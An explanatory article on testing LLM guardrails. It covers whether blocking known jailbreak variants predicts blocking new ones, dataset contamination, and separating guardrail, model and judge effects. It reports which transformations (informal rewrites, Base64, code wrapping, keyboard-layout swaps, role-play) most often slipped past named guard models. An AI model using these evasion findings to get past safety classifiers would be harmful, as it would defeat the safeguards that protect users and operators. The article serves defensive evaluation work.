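A fixed test suite shows whether a guardrail blocks known variants. The guardrail's success against new ones depends on how much they differ from those in the suite and on its training data. When researchers tested guardrails on unfamiliar prompts and transformations, protection carried over almost completely in some cases and very little in others.

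### Four kinds of coverage

A suite's coverage has four parts, and a large number of tests can hide a gap in any of them:

- Failure modes, such as revealing a phone number or changing someone's delivery address.
- Transformations, such as Base64, role-play or paraphrase.
- Combinations of a failure mode and a transformation. A suite that asks for phone numbers in Base64 and for address changes in plain English hasn't tested address changes in Base64.
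- Entry points, the places where text enters the system, such as the user's message, an attached file or the result of a tool call.

garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature that separates the technique of an attack from its intent. The technique is the way the request arrives, for example as a role-play about a grandmother. The intent is the behaviour the attack tries to produce, for example giving out product keys for software. An ordinary garak probe has one fixed intent, but a newer type runs one technique against many, and garak then crosses techniques with intents in a table. The developers called the feature experimental and incomplete in July 2026, but testers can draw up such a table by hand for any suite.

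Here is an invented one for the customer-service assistant. The cells give passes out of scored tests:

| Technique | Reveals a phone number | Changes an address | Grants a false refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40/40 | 40/40 | |
| 13 encodings | 520/520 | | |
| Role-play | 38/40 | 0/0 | |
| Paraphrase | | | |

The overall pass rate is 99.7% (638/640), but only four of the 12 cells contain a result. The tests include no attempts to obtain a false refund and no paraphrased prompts.

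A 0/0 is not a pass either, because garak uses it when it could not score any of the target's responses to an intent. A blank cell in garak's own table also needs checking, because the table includes only the newer type of probe, and an ordinary probe may have tested the same combination elsewhere in the run.

A table of this kind doesn't record entry points, so a tester would need a separate table for each one. The entry point can matter a great deal. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 27.4% of instructions hidden in outside content. The paper gives no results for LlamaGuard or Prompt Guard on attacks on an agent's tool calls, because neither can read the descriptions of the tools an agent may use.

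### Why more encodings may add little

The 520 encoding tests in the example apply 13 encodings to each of 40 probes. The guardrail might pass all 520 for the same reason, such as a rule that blocks any message that doesn't look like ordinary language. Adding a fourteenth encoding would then produce 40 more passes but almost no new information.

Garak's maintainers apply a similar standard to new probes. According to *Writing a Probe*, they judge novelty by how similar a probe is to existing ones, and they want evidence that it gets through somewhere that other probes don't. Every probe they accept makes each run slower and more expensive for users.

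Results for a real guardrail show how similar transformations can hide a weakness. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, introduce a small guardrail model for Russian and English. They put about 345 harmful Russian requests through eight transformations, five of which they had also used in training:

| Form of the request | Used in training? | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
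| Original | Yes | 4.1% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9% |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.2% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% |
| Informal rewrite | No | 30.7% |

Seven of the eight transformations change only the characters. The guardrail missed 9.7% of those variants on average, compared with 30.7% of the informal rewrites. The average for all eight is 12.3%. Adding ten more character changes with the same 9.7% average would lower the overall figure to about 10.9%, but the guardrail would still miss 30.7% of the informal rewrites.

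The training data also included leetspeak, invisible characters and phonetic spelling, but this test left them out. The presence of a transformation in a guardrail's training data therefore doesn't show that the guardrail can handle it.

### The keyboard layout result

Character changes are not all interchangeable. HiveTraceGuard-Pro performed badly on one of them because the training and test versions differed slightly.

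People sometimes type Russian with the keyboard set to English, which turns each Russian letter into whatever character shares its key. Oblakov and colleagues applied this transformation in both training and testing, but the two versions treated six letters differently. The training version turned all six into punctuation marks, while the test version left five unchanged and turned the sixth, ё, into a backtick. With this mismatch, an early build of the guardrail missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the test version, about 230 of 345.

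The developers then made the training version match the test and rebalanced the transformed examples in the training data. The released build missed 12.5%, or about 43.

The 67.5% figure measured how well the guardrail handled substitutions that were partly missing from its training, so it gave some information about unfamiliar transformations. By the time of the 12.5% result, the guardrail had trained on thousands of examples made with the same substitutions as the test, and only the individual requests were new. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the guardrail would cope better with another keyboard layout it hadn't seen.

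Oblakov and colleagues also warn that the comparison was not controlled. The two builds differed in more than the keyboard substitutions, so the figures show the direction of the change but not how much of it came from matching the two versions. A build between the two missed only 6.1%. The final rebalancing doubled that rate but reduced false alarms, which shows that the mix of training data alone can change the miss rate substantially.

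In an earlier line of models, the developers removed all the keyboard examples from the training data, and the share of requests in that form that the model missed rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. They concluded that the model had not generalised to the unseen layout. The 62.6% isn't directly comparable with the 67.5% because the builds differed, but both results suggest that this guardrail needed to train on the substitutions themselves.

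Yet the same guardrail handled all capitals and all lower case well without training on either. Its training included random capitals, which may have been similar enough. To a person, the two keyboard versions probably look more alike than random capitals and lower case do, so testers can't reliably judge by eye which transformations a guardrail will treat alike.

### The same requests in unfamiliar forms

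A simple way to measure the effect of an unfamiliar form is to keep the requests the same and change only the transformation. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, did this with LlamaGuard-8B. They took 100 unsafe requests in ordinary English and made three variants of each, one from each family of attack:

| Form | Blocked by LlamaGuard-8B |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| SmartGPT (role-play template) | 50% |
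| Code Chameleon (request inside computer code) | 20% |
| Base64 (encoding) | 12% |

The subject of the requests was the same in every row, so it can't explain these drops. But LlamaGuard also missed 28 of the requests in plain English, so the encoding accounts for only part of its 88 misses in Base64.

The experiment covers one guardrail and one attack per family. Yang and colleagues describe all three attacks as unseen in LlamaGuard's training, but an outside team can rarely verify that. They also measured only whether attacks got past the guardrail, not whether the model behind it then produced harmful output.

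A guardrail can also do well against one family of automated attack and much worse against another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines prompts, with attacks written by a language model. Each method made 300 attempts, three for each of 100 harmful behaviours. Against the same guard model, 3% of the genetic search's attempts and 19% of the language model's succeeded.

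The language model did better than the genetic search despite a much smaller budget, with a median of 24 candidates per behaviour against 720. The two also succeeded in different places. The genetic search succeeded in only three of the 58 attempts where the language model broke through, so a test with the genetic search alone would have missed nearly all of the weaknesses that the language model found.

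### Ten guardrails on public and novel prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public datasets, but only 33.8% on the 145 that Young wrote for the study.

The size of this drop needs checking, because the two sets had different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the novel ones. A guardrail that allows nearly everything will classify most of those 500 correctly, but the novel set has only 10 harmless prompts for it to get right. Its accuracy will therefore be lower on the novel set even if it is no worse at recognising attacks.

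Young doesn't report separate results for harmful prompts in each set, but his totals make it possible to calculate a range. The lower and upper ends depend on how many of the 10 harmless novel prompts the guardrail got right:

| Guardrail | Public, all | Novel, all | Public, harmful only | Novel, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
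| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the mix makes little difference. Both caught most of the harmful public prompts and well under half of the novel ones. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, however, the reported drop of 26 points seems to come almost entirely from the mix. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the public set and roughly the same share in the novel set. (One of the paper's tables adds up to 1,545 prompts, so the calculation uses the category counts that match its reported total.)

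The score on novel prompts is a better basis for choosing a guardrail than the drop in score between the two sets, because a guardrail that does badly on both, as LlamaGuard-3-8B did, can also have a small drop. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for having the smallest drop. Granite's figures are hard to interpret, however. It handled only 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly, yet Young reports that it allowed just 12.5% of them. For the remainder, more than a third, it probably gave outputs that counted as neither a block nor an approval under his scoring rules. In about 11% of all its responses, Granite answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it.

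The novel prompts also differed from the public ones in content as well as form. Many presented a request as business or academic research, and some were mild enough that a guardrail could reasonably allow them. One example in the paper asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with one another, but labellers can agree by following a rule that a company wouldn't want its guardrail to apply.

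Young acknowledges that he wrote the prompts himself and may have favoured styles he expected to work, and that the small number of prompts gives a margin of error of about eight points. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fall from about 90% to at most 36%. Qwen3Guard clearly did much worse on these prompts than on the public ones, but how it would do on new prompts written by someone else is less clear.

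### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers normally test a classifier on examples they kept out of training. But if they hold out a random part of each dataset, the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples and have similar wording and layout. Fomin measured how much this inflates the test results.

He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal states. He then compared random splits with a stricter method, in which he trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out. He merged two very similar datasets, so this took 17 rounds.

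The main measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 under the usual test, which splits the data at random, and 0.912 under a stricter test, which leaves out whole datasets. The classifier put about one pair in 250 in the wrong order under the usual test and about one in 11 under the stricter one. Across four underlying models, AUC differed between the two tests by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

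The average hides large differences between datasets. These are some of the accuracy figures for the Llama-based classifier:

| Dataset | Other examples in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The two columns use different samples, so the gaps are approximate, but the high scores in the middle column don't predict which datasets have large gaps. The results also depended on the underlying model. When one attack dataset was left out of training, the Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of that dataset's prompts, while a classifier based on a small Qwen model caught none.

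Fomin suspected that the classifiers were learning to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of his datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier that recognised the style of a company e-mail could therefore mark every message from the e-mail dataset as harmless, regardless of whether it contained an attack. He supported this by showing that another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

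The explanation is incomplete. When he removed 14 of the features that seemed most tied to particular datasets, AUC barely changed, so he doesn't claim that those features cause the gap. Seven standard methods for helping classifiers generalise didn't close it either.

Fomin tested his own classifiers, not finished products, and a new dataset may contain familiar jailbreaks in a slightly different style rather than new transformations. He also says that his method doesn't measure resistance to adaptive attackers. His result about how to choose test examples does carry over to variant suites. Setting aside a random 20% of a suite's variants leaves close relatives of each one in the training data, so the score is likely to overstate how well the guardrail handles a family of jailbreaks absent from that data.

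### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test material, or something very close to it, gets into a guardrail's training data. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Developers of red-team tools publish jailbreak templates, guardrail developers collect them to improve their products, and customers then test those products with the same tools.

Oblakov and colleagues openly document that HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data includes 19,398 examples they made by placing harmful requests inside templates from garak, PyRIT, another tool and their own red-team suite. Training a guardrail on well-known attacks makes sense, but if a customer later runs garak against it and gets a high pass rate, that result will partly reflect the guardrail's training on garak's templates.

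The developers checked whether their training data overlapped with the benchmarks they had used. In S-Eval, a public set of attacks, about 10% of the prompts overlapped, all in one category whose templates appeared word for word in the training data. The guardrail caught 99.6% of the prompts in that category and 78.4% of the rest, or 80.6% overall.

Suppose the developers added the templates behind another tenth of S-Eval, and the guardrail learned to catch 99.6% of those prompts as well. If it had previously caught them at the same rate as the rest, the total would rise by about two points to 82.7%, with no improvement on the remaining 80% of the benchmark. If the developers added every template, the total could approach 100% while the guardrail stayed just as weak against attacks that S-Eval doesn't contain.

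Overlap may not explain the entire difference between 99.6% and 78.4%, because the overlapping category may have been easier. Overlap also doesn't always raise a score. On Aegis-2.0, another benchmark, 21.3% of the test prompts overlapped with the training data. Leaving out the 199 exact matches changed the guardrail's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, only from 0.8229 to 0.8230.

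Contamination is also hard to detect. The developers searched for word sequences shared within one language, which misses translations and transformed copies. They found 27.1% overlap for a Russian set of prompt injections and 0.07% for an English translation of it. They point out that the lower figure doesn't make the English version independent of the training data.

An outside tester usually can't search a commercial guardrail's training data. Young suggests contamination as a possible reason for Qwen3Guard's fall, but says he can't prove it. The guardrail may never have been trained on the public prompts and may just be better at recognising openly harmful requests. Either way, the public score would be a poor estimate of how the guardrail handles requests with a more plausible excuse.

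### Evidence that some training generalises

Some defences do stop families they haven't trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it uses. The researchers trained one version on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and GCG attacks, and three further versions on only one of these each:

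| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected, on average |
|---|---|
| All three families | 96.58% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% |
| GCG only | 97.18% |

The version that had seen no jailbreaks during this training did almost exactly as well as the one that had seen two kinds. This is good evidence that a defence can stop forms of jailbreak it wasn't trained on. The result may not carry over to guardrails that run as small, separate classifiers, because AttentionSwitch works inside the main model and can use that model's internal representation of a request. An average can also hide poor results on one family of jailbreaks.

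*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports even better results for AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. The researchers trained it on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each family. AdvGuard caught 99.9% of the attacks in one unseen family and all of them in the others, with no false alarms.

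All four families have the same goal, extracting a system prompt, which may help explain why the results transfer so well. A detector that has learned what such an attempt looks like can recognise it in an unfamiliar form. The test is therefore evidence that the detector generalises to new transformations of a known failure mode, but it doesn't show how the detector would handle a different one. Young's novel prompts changed the subject, framing and wording together, which is probably a harder test.

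Developers who doubt that a guardrail will block new jailbreaks can try to retrain it quickly when one appears. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a commercial guardrail from the Chinese technology company Sangfor. When staff confirm a new type of jailbreak, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models work out how the jailbreak rewrites requests, then apply the same changes to harmful and harmless requests on many subjects, producing about 4,000 training examples. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process it replaced. The researchers say the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff having to take over.

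This shortens the time an attack works, but someone still has to notice the attack first. Ming and colleagues report that their guardrail outperformed unchanging ones on six new threats, but it had trained on examples of those threats. The comparison shows the value of fast retraining, but not how well the guardrail would do on a seventh threat before any retraining.

*AdaptiveGuard* proposes a similar approach with less human involvement. Its guardrail flags prompts that differ from its training data and learns from them. It typically reaches its best results against a new attack after two updates, so here too the attack is already a known family by the time the guardrail performs well.

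### A test that would answer the question

The studies disagree partly because "new" can mean a new request in a familiar form, a familiar request in a new form, or a new kind of harm. To test whether blocking known variants predicts blocking new ones, developers should hold out whole families of transformations, for example by training on encodings and role-play and testing on paraphrase. They should use the same requests in the training and held-out forms, as Yang and colleagues did, so that differences in subject don't distort the comparison.

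Reports should separate the results for known and held-out families and also give the result for each family. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed an average of 11.3% across the five transformations it had trained on and 14.1% across the three it hadn't. It generalised much less well to informal language than those averages suggest. It missed 30.7% there, compared with 4.6% and 7.0% for the other two held-out transformations, so an attacker using informal language would succeed far more often than the average implies. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors on 12 families and found that improving coverage of one could reduce coverage of others. It recommends reporting detection by family at a fixed false-alarm rate.

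The number of families matters more here than the number of prompts. A thousand paraphrases can show precisely how often a guardrail blocks paraphrases, but they are only one held-out family. Likewise, the confidence intervals in *Beyond AUROC* reflect the limited number of prompts within the observed families and, as the paper notes, don't measure generalisation to unseen strategies.

The held-out families also have to stay private. Once developers change the guardrail to fix failures on the held-out set, that set has become part of development, even if none of its prompts enter the training data. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian attacks until the guardrail was final, then scored it on them once. The guardrail missed 9.0%, compared with 11.4% of the requests in their main development set, so there was no sign of overfitting to the development data. However, the two sets contained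 different kinds of attack, the developers didn't check how much the reserved set still overlapped with the training data, and with only 14 misses the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%.

A private set works properly only once if the team acts on the results, so testers would need to replace it after each round. They could move the used families into the regression suite and write or collect new ones. Publishing the used sets, as Ming and colleagues did with nine of theirs, helps other researchers check the work but also makes the prompts available for training.

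A developer can run this test by leaving each family of variants out of the training data in turn and retraining the guardrail each time. Fomin could do this in minutes with his simple classifiers, but it may be impractical for a large model. A customer can't retrain a commercial guardrail and usually doesn't know what it was trained on. The best available substitute is to test it on a family of variants that the customer's own testers wrote after its release and haven't shown to the vendor.

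## What caused a pass?

A pass in a test of the whole system can come from the guardrail, the model, a bad translation or a dropped connection.

### Seven causes

Suppose a tester translates the 40 phone-number probes into a language with little training data and sends them to the customer-service assistant. The tool records two breaches and 38 passes, a pass rate of 95%. This invented breakdown shows what could lie behind the 38:

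| Cause of the pass | Tests | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail blocked the variant | 10 | Run the guardrail alone |
| The model refused | 11 | Run the model alone |
| The model couldn't understand the language | 12 | Ask harmless questions in the same language |
| The translation lost the request | 2 | Translate the variant back |
| The model invented a phone number | 1 | Compare the response with the customer's record |
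| The judge missed a real phone number | 1 | Have a person read the passes |
| The call timed out | 1 | Check the error log |

Only the first row is evidence that the guardrail works. The guardrail stopped 10 of the 40 variants, or 25%. The assistant also gave out three real phone numbers, one more than the tool recorded.

Some of the other passes protect customers now but might not after a change of model. The company would lose the protection of the 11 refusals if it switched to a more compliant model. An upgrade could turn the 12 misunderstandings into breaches, because a newer model might understand the language better.

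A transformation can also change the meaning of the request it was meant to disguise. A translation might turn a request for one customer's number into a question about how to contact customer service. The assistant gives a correct and harmless answer, and the judge correctly records a pass, but the attack never reached the guardrail.

Whether a useless response counts as a pass depends on the success criterion. Wang and colleagues counted a response as a breach only if their judge rated it fully harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Code that doesn't run could therefore be a pass under the first criterion and a breach under the second.

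Failed calls are the easiest cause to remove. garak gives each attempt a status that shows whether the tool sent it, received a response and evaluated that response. Comparing the number of evaluated attempts with the number planned shows whether any are missing. A home-made script that marks every test as a pass until it finds a breach would count each timeout as a pass.

### Variants the model can't read

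In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), the researchers planned to test models with requests in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. None of the models could decode it, so the researchers left out the results. They also dropped Llama-3.1-8B from their Base64 test because the model couldn't decode that encoding.

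If they had kept it, Llama-3.1-8B would probably have looked safer than the two Qwen models in the same test. The Qwen models could read Base64, and about a fifth of their responses scored above the paper's threshold for harm. The same problem may partly explain why the unprotected bot in NVIDIA's 2023 scan passed 90.3% of the encoding tests.

Testers can check whether the model can read the variants by putting harmless requests through the same transformation and sending them with the guardrail off. For example, they could ask for the shop's opening hours in Base64. If the model answers only 12 of 40 such requests correctly, it can probably read about 30% of the harmful ones too. No breaches in 40 Base64 variants would then be closer to no breaches in 12. Three breaches would be 7.5% of the variants sent, but 25% of those the model could read.

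This reasoning assumes that a model reads harmful and harmless text equally well. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested the assumption on four models and four encodings, including two that none of the models could read. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the model's decoding scores for harmful and harmless text differed by at most 0.02.

Half of those combinations add little evidence, because a model that can't read an encoding at all will score about the same on any text. In seven of the eight combinations with readable encodings, the scores on harmless and harmful text differed by 0.02 or less. The exception was Tülu-3-8B with look-alike letters, which scored 0.10 lower on harmless text. The check therefore seems reliable for encodings that change only the appearance of letters. It may be less reliable for translation, since harmful requests can contain rarer words than questions about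 opening hours.

### Testing the guardrail and model separately

To separate the causes, the tester saves the variants and uses the same ones in three runs:

1. Send each variant to the guardrail alone and record whether it allows or blocks it.
2. Send each variant to the model with the guardrail off, keeping the same system prompt, tools and settings.
3. Send each variant to the whole system.

The check with harmless text then helps to distinguish a refusal from a misunderstanding. Together, the results narrow down the cause of each pass:

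| Guardrail alone | Model alone | Likely meaning of a pass in the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Breach | The guardrail prevented a breach |
| Block | Refusal | The guardrail worked, but the model would have refused anyway |
| Block | Misunderstanding | The guardrail worked, but this model couldn't have carried out the request |
| Allow | Refusal | The model stopped the attack |
| Allow | Misunderstanding | Neither recognised the attack, and a better model might comply |
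| Allow | Breach | The model happened to refuse this time, the judge missed a breach or the call failed |

The top row matters most to a company deciding whether a guardrail is worth its cost. The next two rows still count as blocks and show what the guardrail might contribute if the company changed its model.

Each run needs several responses per variant, because a single random response can put a variant in the wrong row.

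For an output guardrail, the tester can save the responses from the model-only run and run the guardrail on them. The share of confirmed breaches that the guardrail blocks then measures its performance without counting the model's refusals as the guardrail's successes.

### Blocks and breaches in the guardrail benchmark

Most published results contain only some of these runs. Wang and colleagues come close to a full set, because they tested the models without guardrails and reported the ASR beside the pass guardrail rate (PGR), the share of attacks that got past the guardrail. (The "pass" in its name is therefore a bypass, and a low PGR is good.)

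For an input guardrail, 1 − PGR is the share of attacks it blocked. The results for WildGuard against the request-splitting attack DrAttack show how little this can reveal about the harm prevented. Each column covers 100 attacks:

| | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13b |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches without WildGuard | 10 | 78 |
| Attacks that WildGuard blocked | 50 | 51 |
| Breaches with WildGuard | 8 | 33 |

WildGuard blocked almost the same number of attacks on Vicuna and Llama. It prevented about 45 breaches on Vicuna and two on Llama, where most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. The difference of two on Llama could easily be chance. The prompts also differed between the two models.

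ASR can hide differences between guardrails when the model behind them refuses a lot. Prompt Guard and SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to look for harmful parts of a request, had almost the same average ASR on Llama:

| | ASR, Llama-3-8B | ASR, Vicuna-13b | PGR, Llama-3-8B | PGR, Vicuna-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| SelfDefend (direct version) | 16.0% | 24.0% | 42.5% | 43.3% |

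A company that compared the two on Llama by ASR alone would have thought them equally good. On Vicuna, which refuses less often, their ASRs were ten points apart. The PGR showed the difference on both models.

When the guardrail runs after the model, its PGR also depends on how often the model refuses. Only a harmful response that the guardrail misses counts as a bypass, and a refusal contains nothing harmful, so refusals lower the PGR.

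GuardReasoner, a guardrail that reasons step by step before deciding, had a PGR of 28.0% on Llama when it checked the input and 14.1% when it checked the output. Wang and colleagues credit the output version with "superior precision", but much of its advantage could come from Llama's refusals. Without a guardrail, 23.7% of attacks on Llama succeeded, and with the output version 14.1% did, so the guardrail reduced successful attacks by about 40%, not the 86% that its PGR suggests. The paper's overall ranking averages PGR with four other measures, so it favours guardrails that run after the model.

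### How judge errors change the rate

Even with separate runs, a tester still depends on the judge. Suppose the true share of tests that end in a breach is *a*. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real breaches it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless results it wrongly calls breaches. As Chouldechova and colleagues show for tests with one response per prompt, the reported rate will on average be

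expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term covers real breaches that the judge catches, and the second covers false ones. If the true rate is 2%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 5%, then

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067, or 6.7%

The reported rate is more than three times the true one. In 1,000 tests, the average result would be:

| | Judged a breach | Judged a pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
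| Real breach | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No breach | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Most reported breaches are false alarms because harmless results are so much more common than real breaches. If improving the guardrail halves the true breach rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to about 5.9%, and it would still be 5% for a system with no breaches.

A judge's precision, the share of its reported breaches that are real, can be misleading for the same reason. It is 27% in this example (18/67), but the same judge would have a precision of about 95% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the tool's developers measure precision and recall (another name for TPR) on labelled responses. To estimate how errors affect a scan, a user also needs the FPR, because precision changes with the breach rate.

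Fan-out makes false alarms worse if the tester counts probes instead of tests. Suppose a safe system receives seven forms of each probe, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of responses at random. The chance that at least one form appears to succeed is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

About 12 of 40 probes would then appear to cause a breach, although none did.

Missed breaches are the more direct problem when interpreting a pass. Some of garak's detectors look for a fixed marker, such as the name of the character a jailbreak tells the model to play. If the model complies without using the marker, the detector records a pass. According to garak, the developers haven't evaluated every detector, and the tool calculates confidence intervals as if a detector were perfect when no error rates are available. An interval around a reported 6.7% could therefore leave out the true rate of 2%.

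### Correcting the rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

a = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the example above, the formula gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges, using error rates estimated from human-labelled responses.

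The correction fails if TPR and FPR are equal, because the judge then flags harmless responses as often as breaches. The formula would divide by zero, so the derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case. When the two rates are close, small errors in the reported ASR become large errors in the estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)². The correction multiplies the sampling error in the reported ASR by about 1.2 when the difference is 0.85, and by ten when it is 0.1.

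A low breach rate is hard to estimate even with a good judge, because the estimate depends heavily on the exact FPR. Suppose the tester uses an FPR of 5% but the real figure is 6%. The reported ASR will average about 7.7%, and the correction will give 3.2% instead of the true 2%. If the real FPR is 4%, the correction will give about 0.8%. Measuring an FPR of 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 labelled harmless responses. The estimate can also be negative, as it would be here if the reported rate were 4%, which is a sign that the data can't distinguish the true rate from zero.

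The number of tests also limits how precisely a run can measure the ASR. With 280 tests, a reported ASR of 6.7% has a margin of error of about three points. Correcting for the judge's error rates widens the margin to 3.4 points, even if the tester knows those rates exactly, so the true ASR could be anywhere from zero to more than 5%.

Comparing two systems is harder still, because a judge that is equally accurate on both may make different errors on each, which can make the comparison unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true breach rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both, but their expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. It follows that the judge catches 76% of breaches on the first system and 90% on the second, with false positive rates of 16% and 30%.

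They also cite a real case in which researchers found that two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful. Such mistakes were rare with other models.

Fiedler found that reusing one system's error rates for another, to save labelling work, can make a comparison between them worse. In one of his simulations, the judge's TPR − FPR was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and the shared correction was further from the truth than the judge's raw results. He saw a similar failure when real judges marked biology exam answers for correctness: a shared correction put the weaker model ahead with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies when judges look for breaches.

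A different method, PPI++, was more stable in his tests. In simplified form, it takes the breach rate that people found in a labelled sample and adds the judge's rate on the full run minus its rate on the sample. If people find breaches in 2% of the sample, and the judge flags 6% of the sample and 6.7% of the full run, the estimate is 2 + (6.7 − 6) = 2.7%. The full method also sets a weight for the adjustment. It needs labelled responses from each system being compared.

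### Two judges, two rankings

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts, 50 from each of five attack families, to each of seven open models. They had two judges score the same set of responses.

Their rule-based judge counted a response as a refusal if it was shorter than 50 characters or contained a phrase from a fixed list. It counted everything else as a success for the attacker. Their content judge was a language model, Phi-4, which labelled each response as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The researchers counted the first two labels as successes. The judges gave these overall rates:

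| Model | Rule-based judge | Content judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| All models | 27.0% | 29.1% |

Under the rule-based judge, Llama-3.1-8B appeared to be the most vulnerable of the seven models, and far worse than the older Llama-3-8B. Under the content judge, it had the second-lowest rate of successful jailbreaks, almost level with Llama-3-8B. The two judges' totals across all seven models differ by only about two points because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

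Much of the gap between the two Llama models came from how the rule-based judge handled apostrophes. Its list of refusals used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 apparent breaches were refusals of this kind. Counting them as refusals lowers the model's breach rate from 40.8% to 21.2%, even without using the content judge. The length rule also counted many confused attempts at decoding as successes, because they were longer than 50 characters.

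A rule like this could cause the opposite mistake in the customer-service test. A reply containing only a customer's phone number would be shorter than 50 characters, so the judge would classify it as a refusal.

The content judge's figures are uncertain as well. Niloy and Rahaman hadn't checked it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The judge received only the first 500 characters of each response, so it could have missed harmful content further down. The judge, Phi-4, was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own responses.

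Most of the apparent breaches were only partly harmful. If only responses labelled fully harmful count, the rate is 1.6% for Llama-3-8B (four responses) and 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B (one response). The content judge's results therefore support the finding that the large gap was an error, but 18% is a poor estimate of how often either model gives a fully harmful response.

### Errors that differ by transformation

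Transformations change the model's responses as well as its prompts. An encoded request may produce garbled text that a judge mistakes for harmful content, while a polite paraphrase may produce a polite leak that it overlooks. Suppose a judge has these error rates:

| | True breach rate | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2% | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Paraphrase | 5% | 60% | 2% | 4.9% |

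Paraphrase causes two and a half times as many breaches as Base64, but the reported rates make Base64 look more than twice as dangerous. A team that trusted those rates would fix the wrong weakness first.

Correcting both results with the judge's average error rates, a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 6%, makes the comparison worse. The estimates would be 8.1% for Base64 and −1.6% for paraphrase. Only separate error rates for each transformation would put the results in the right order.

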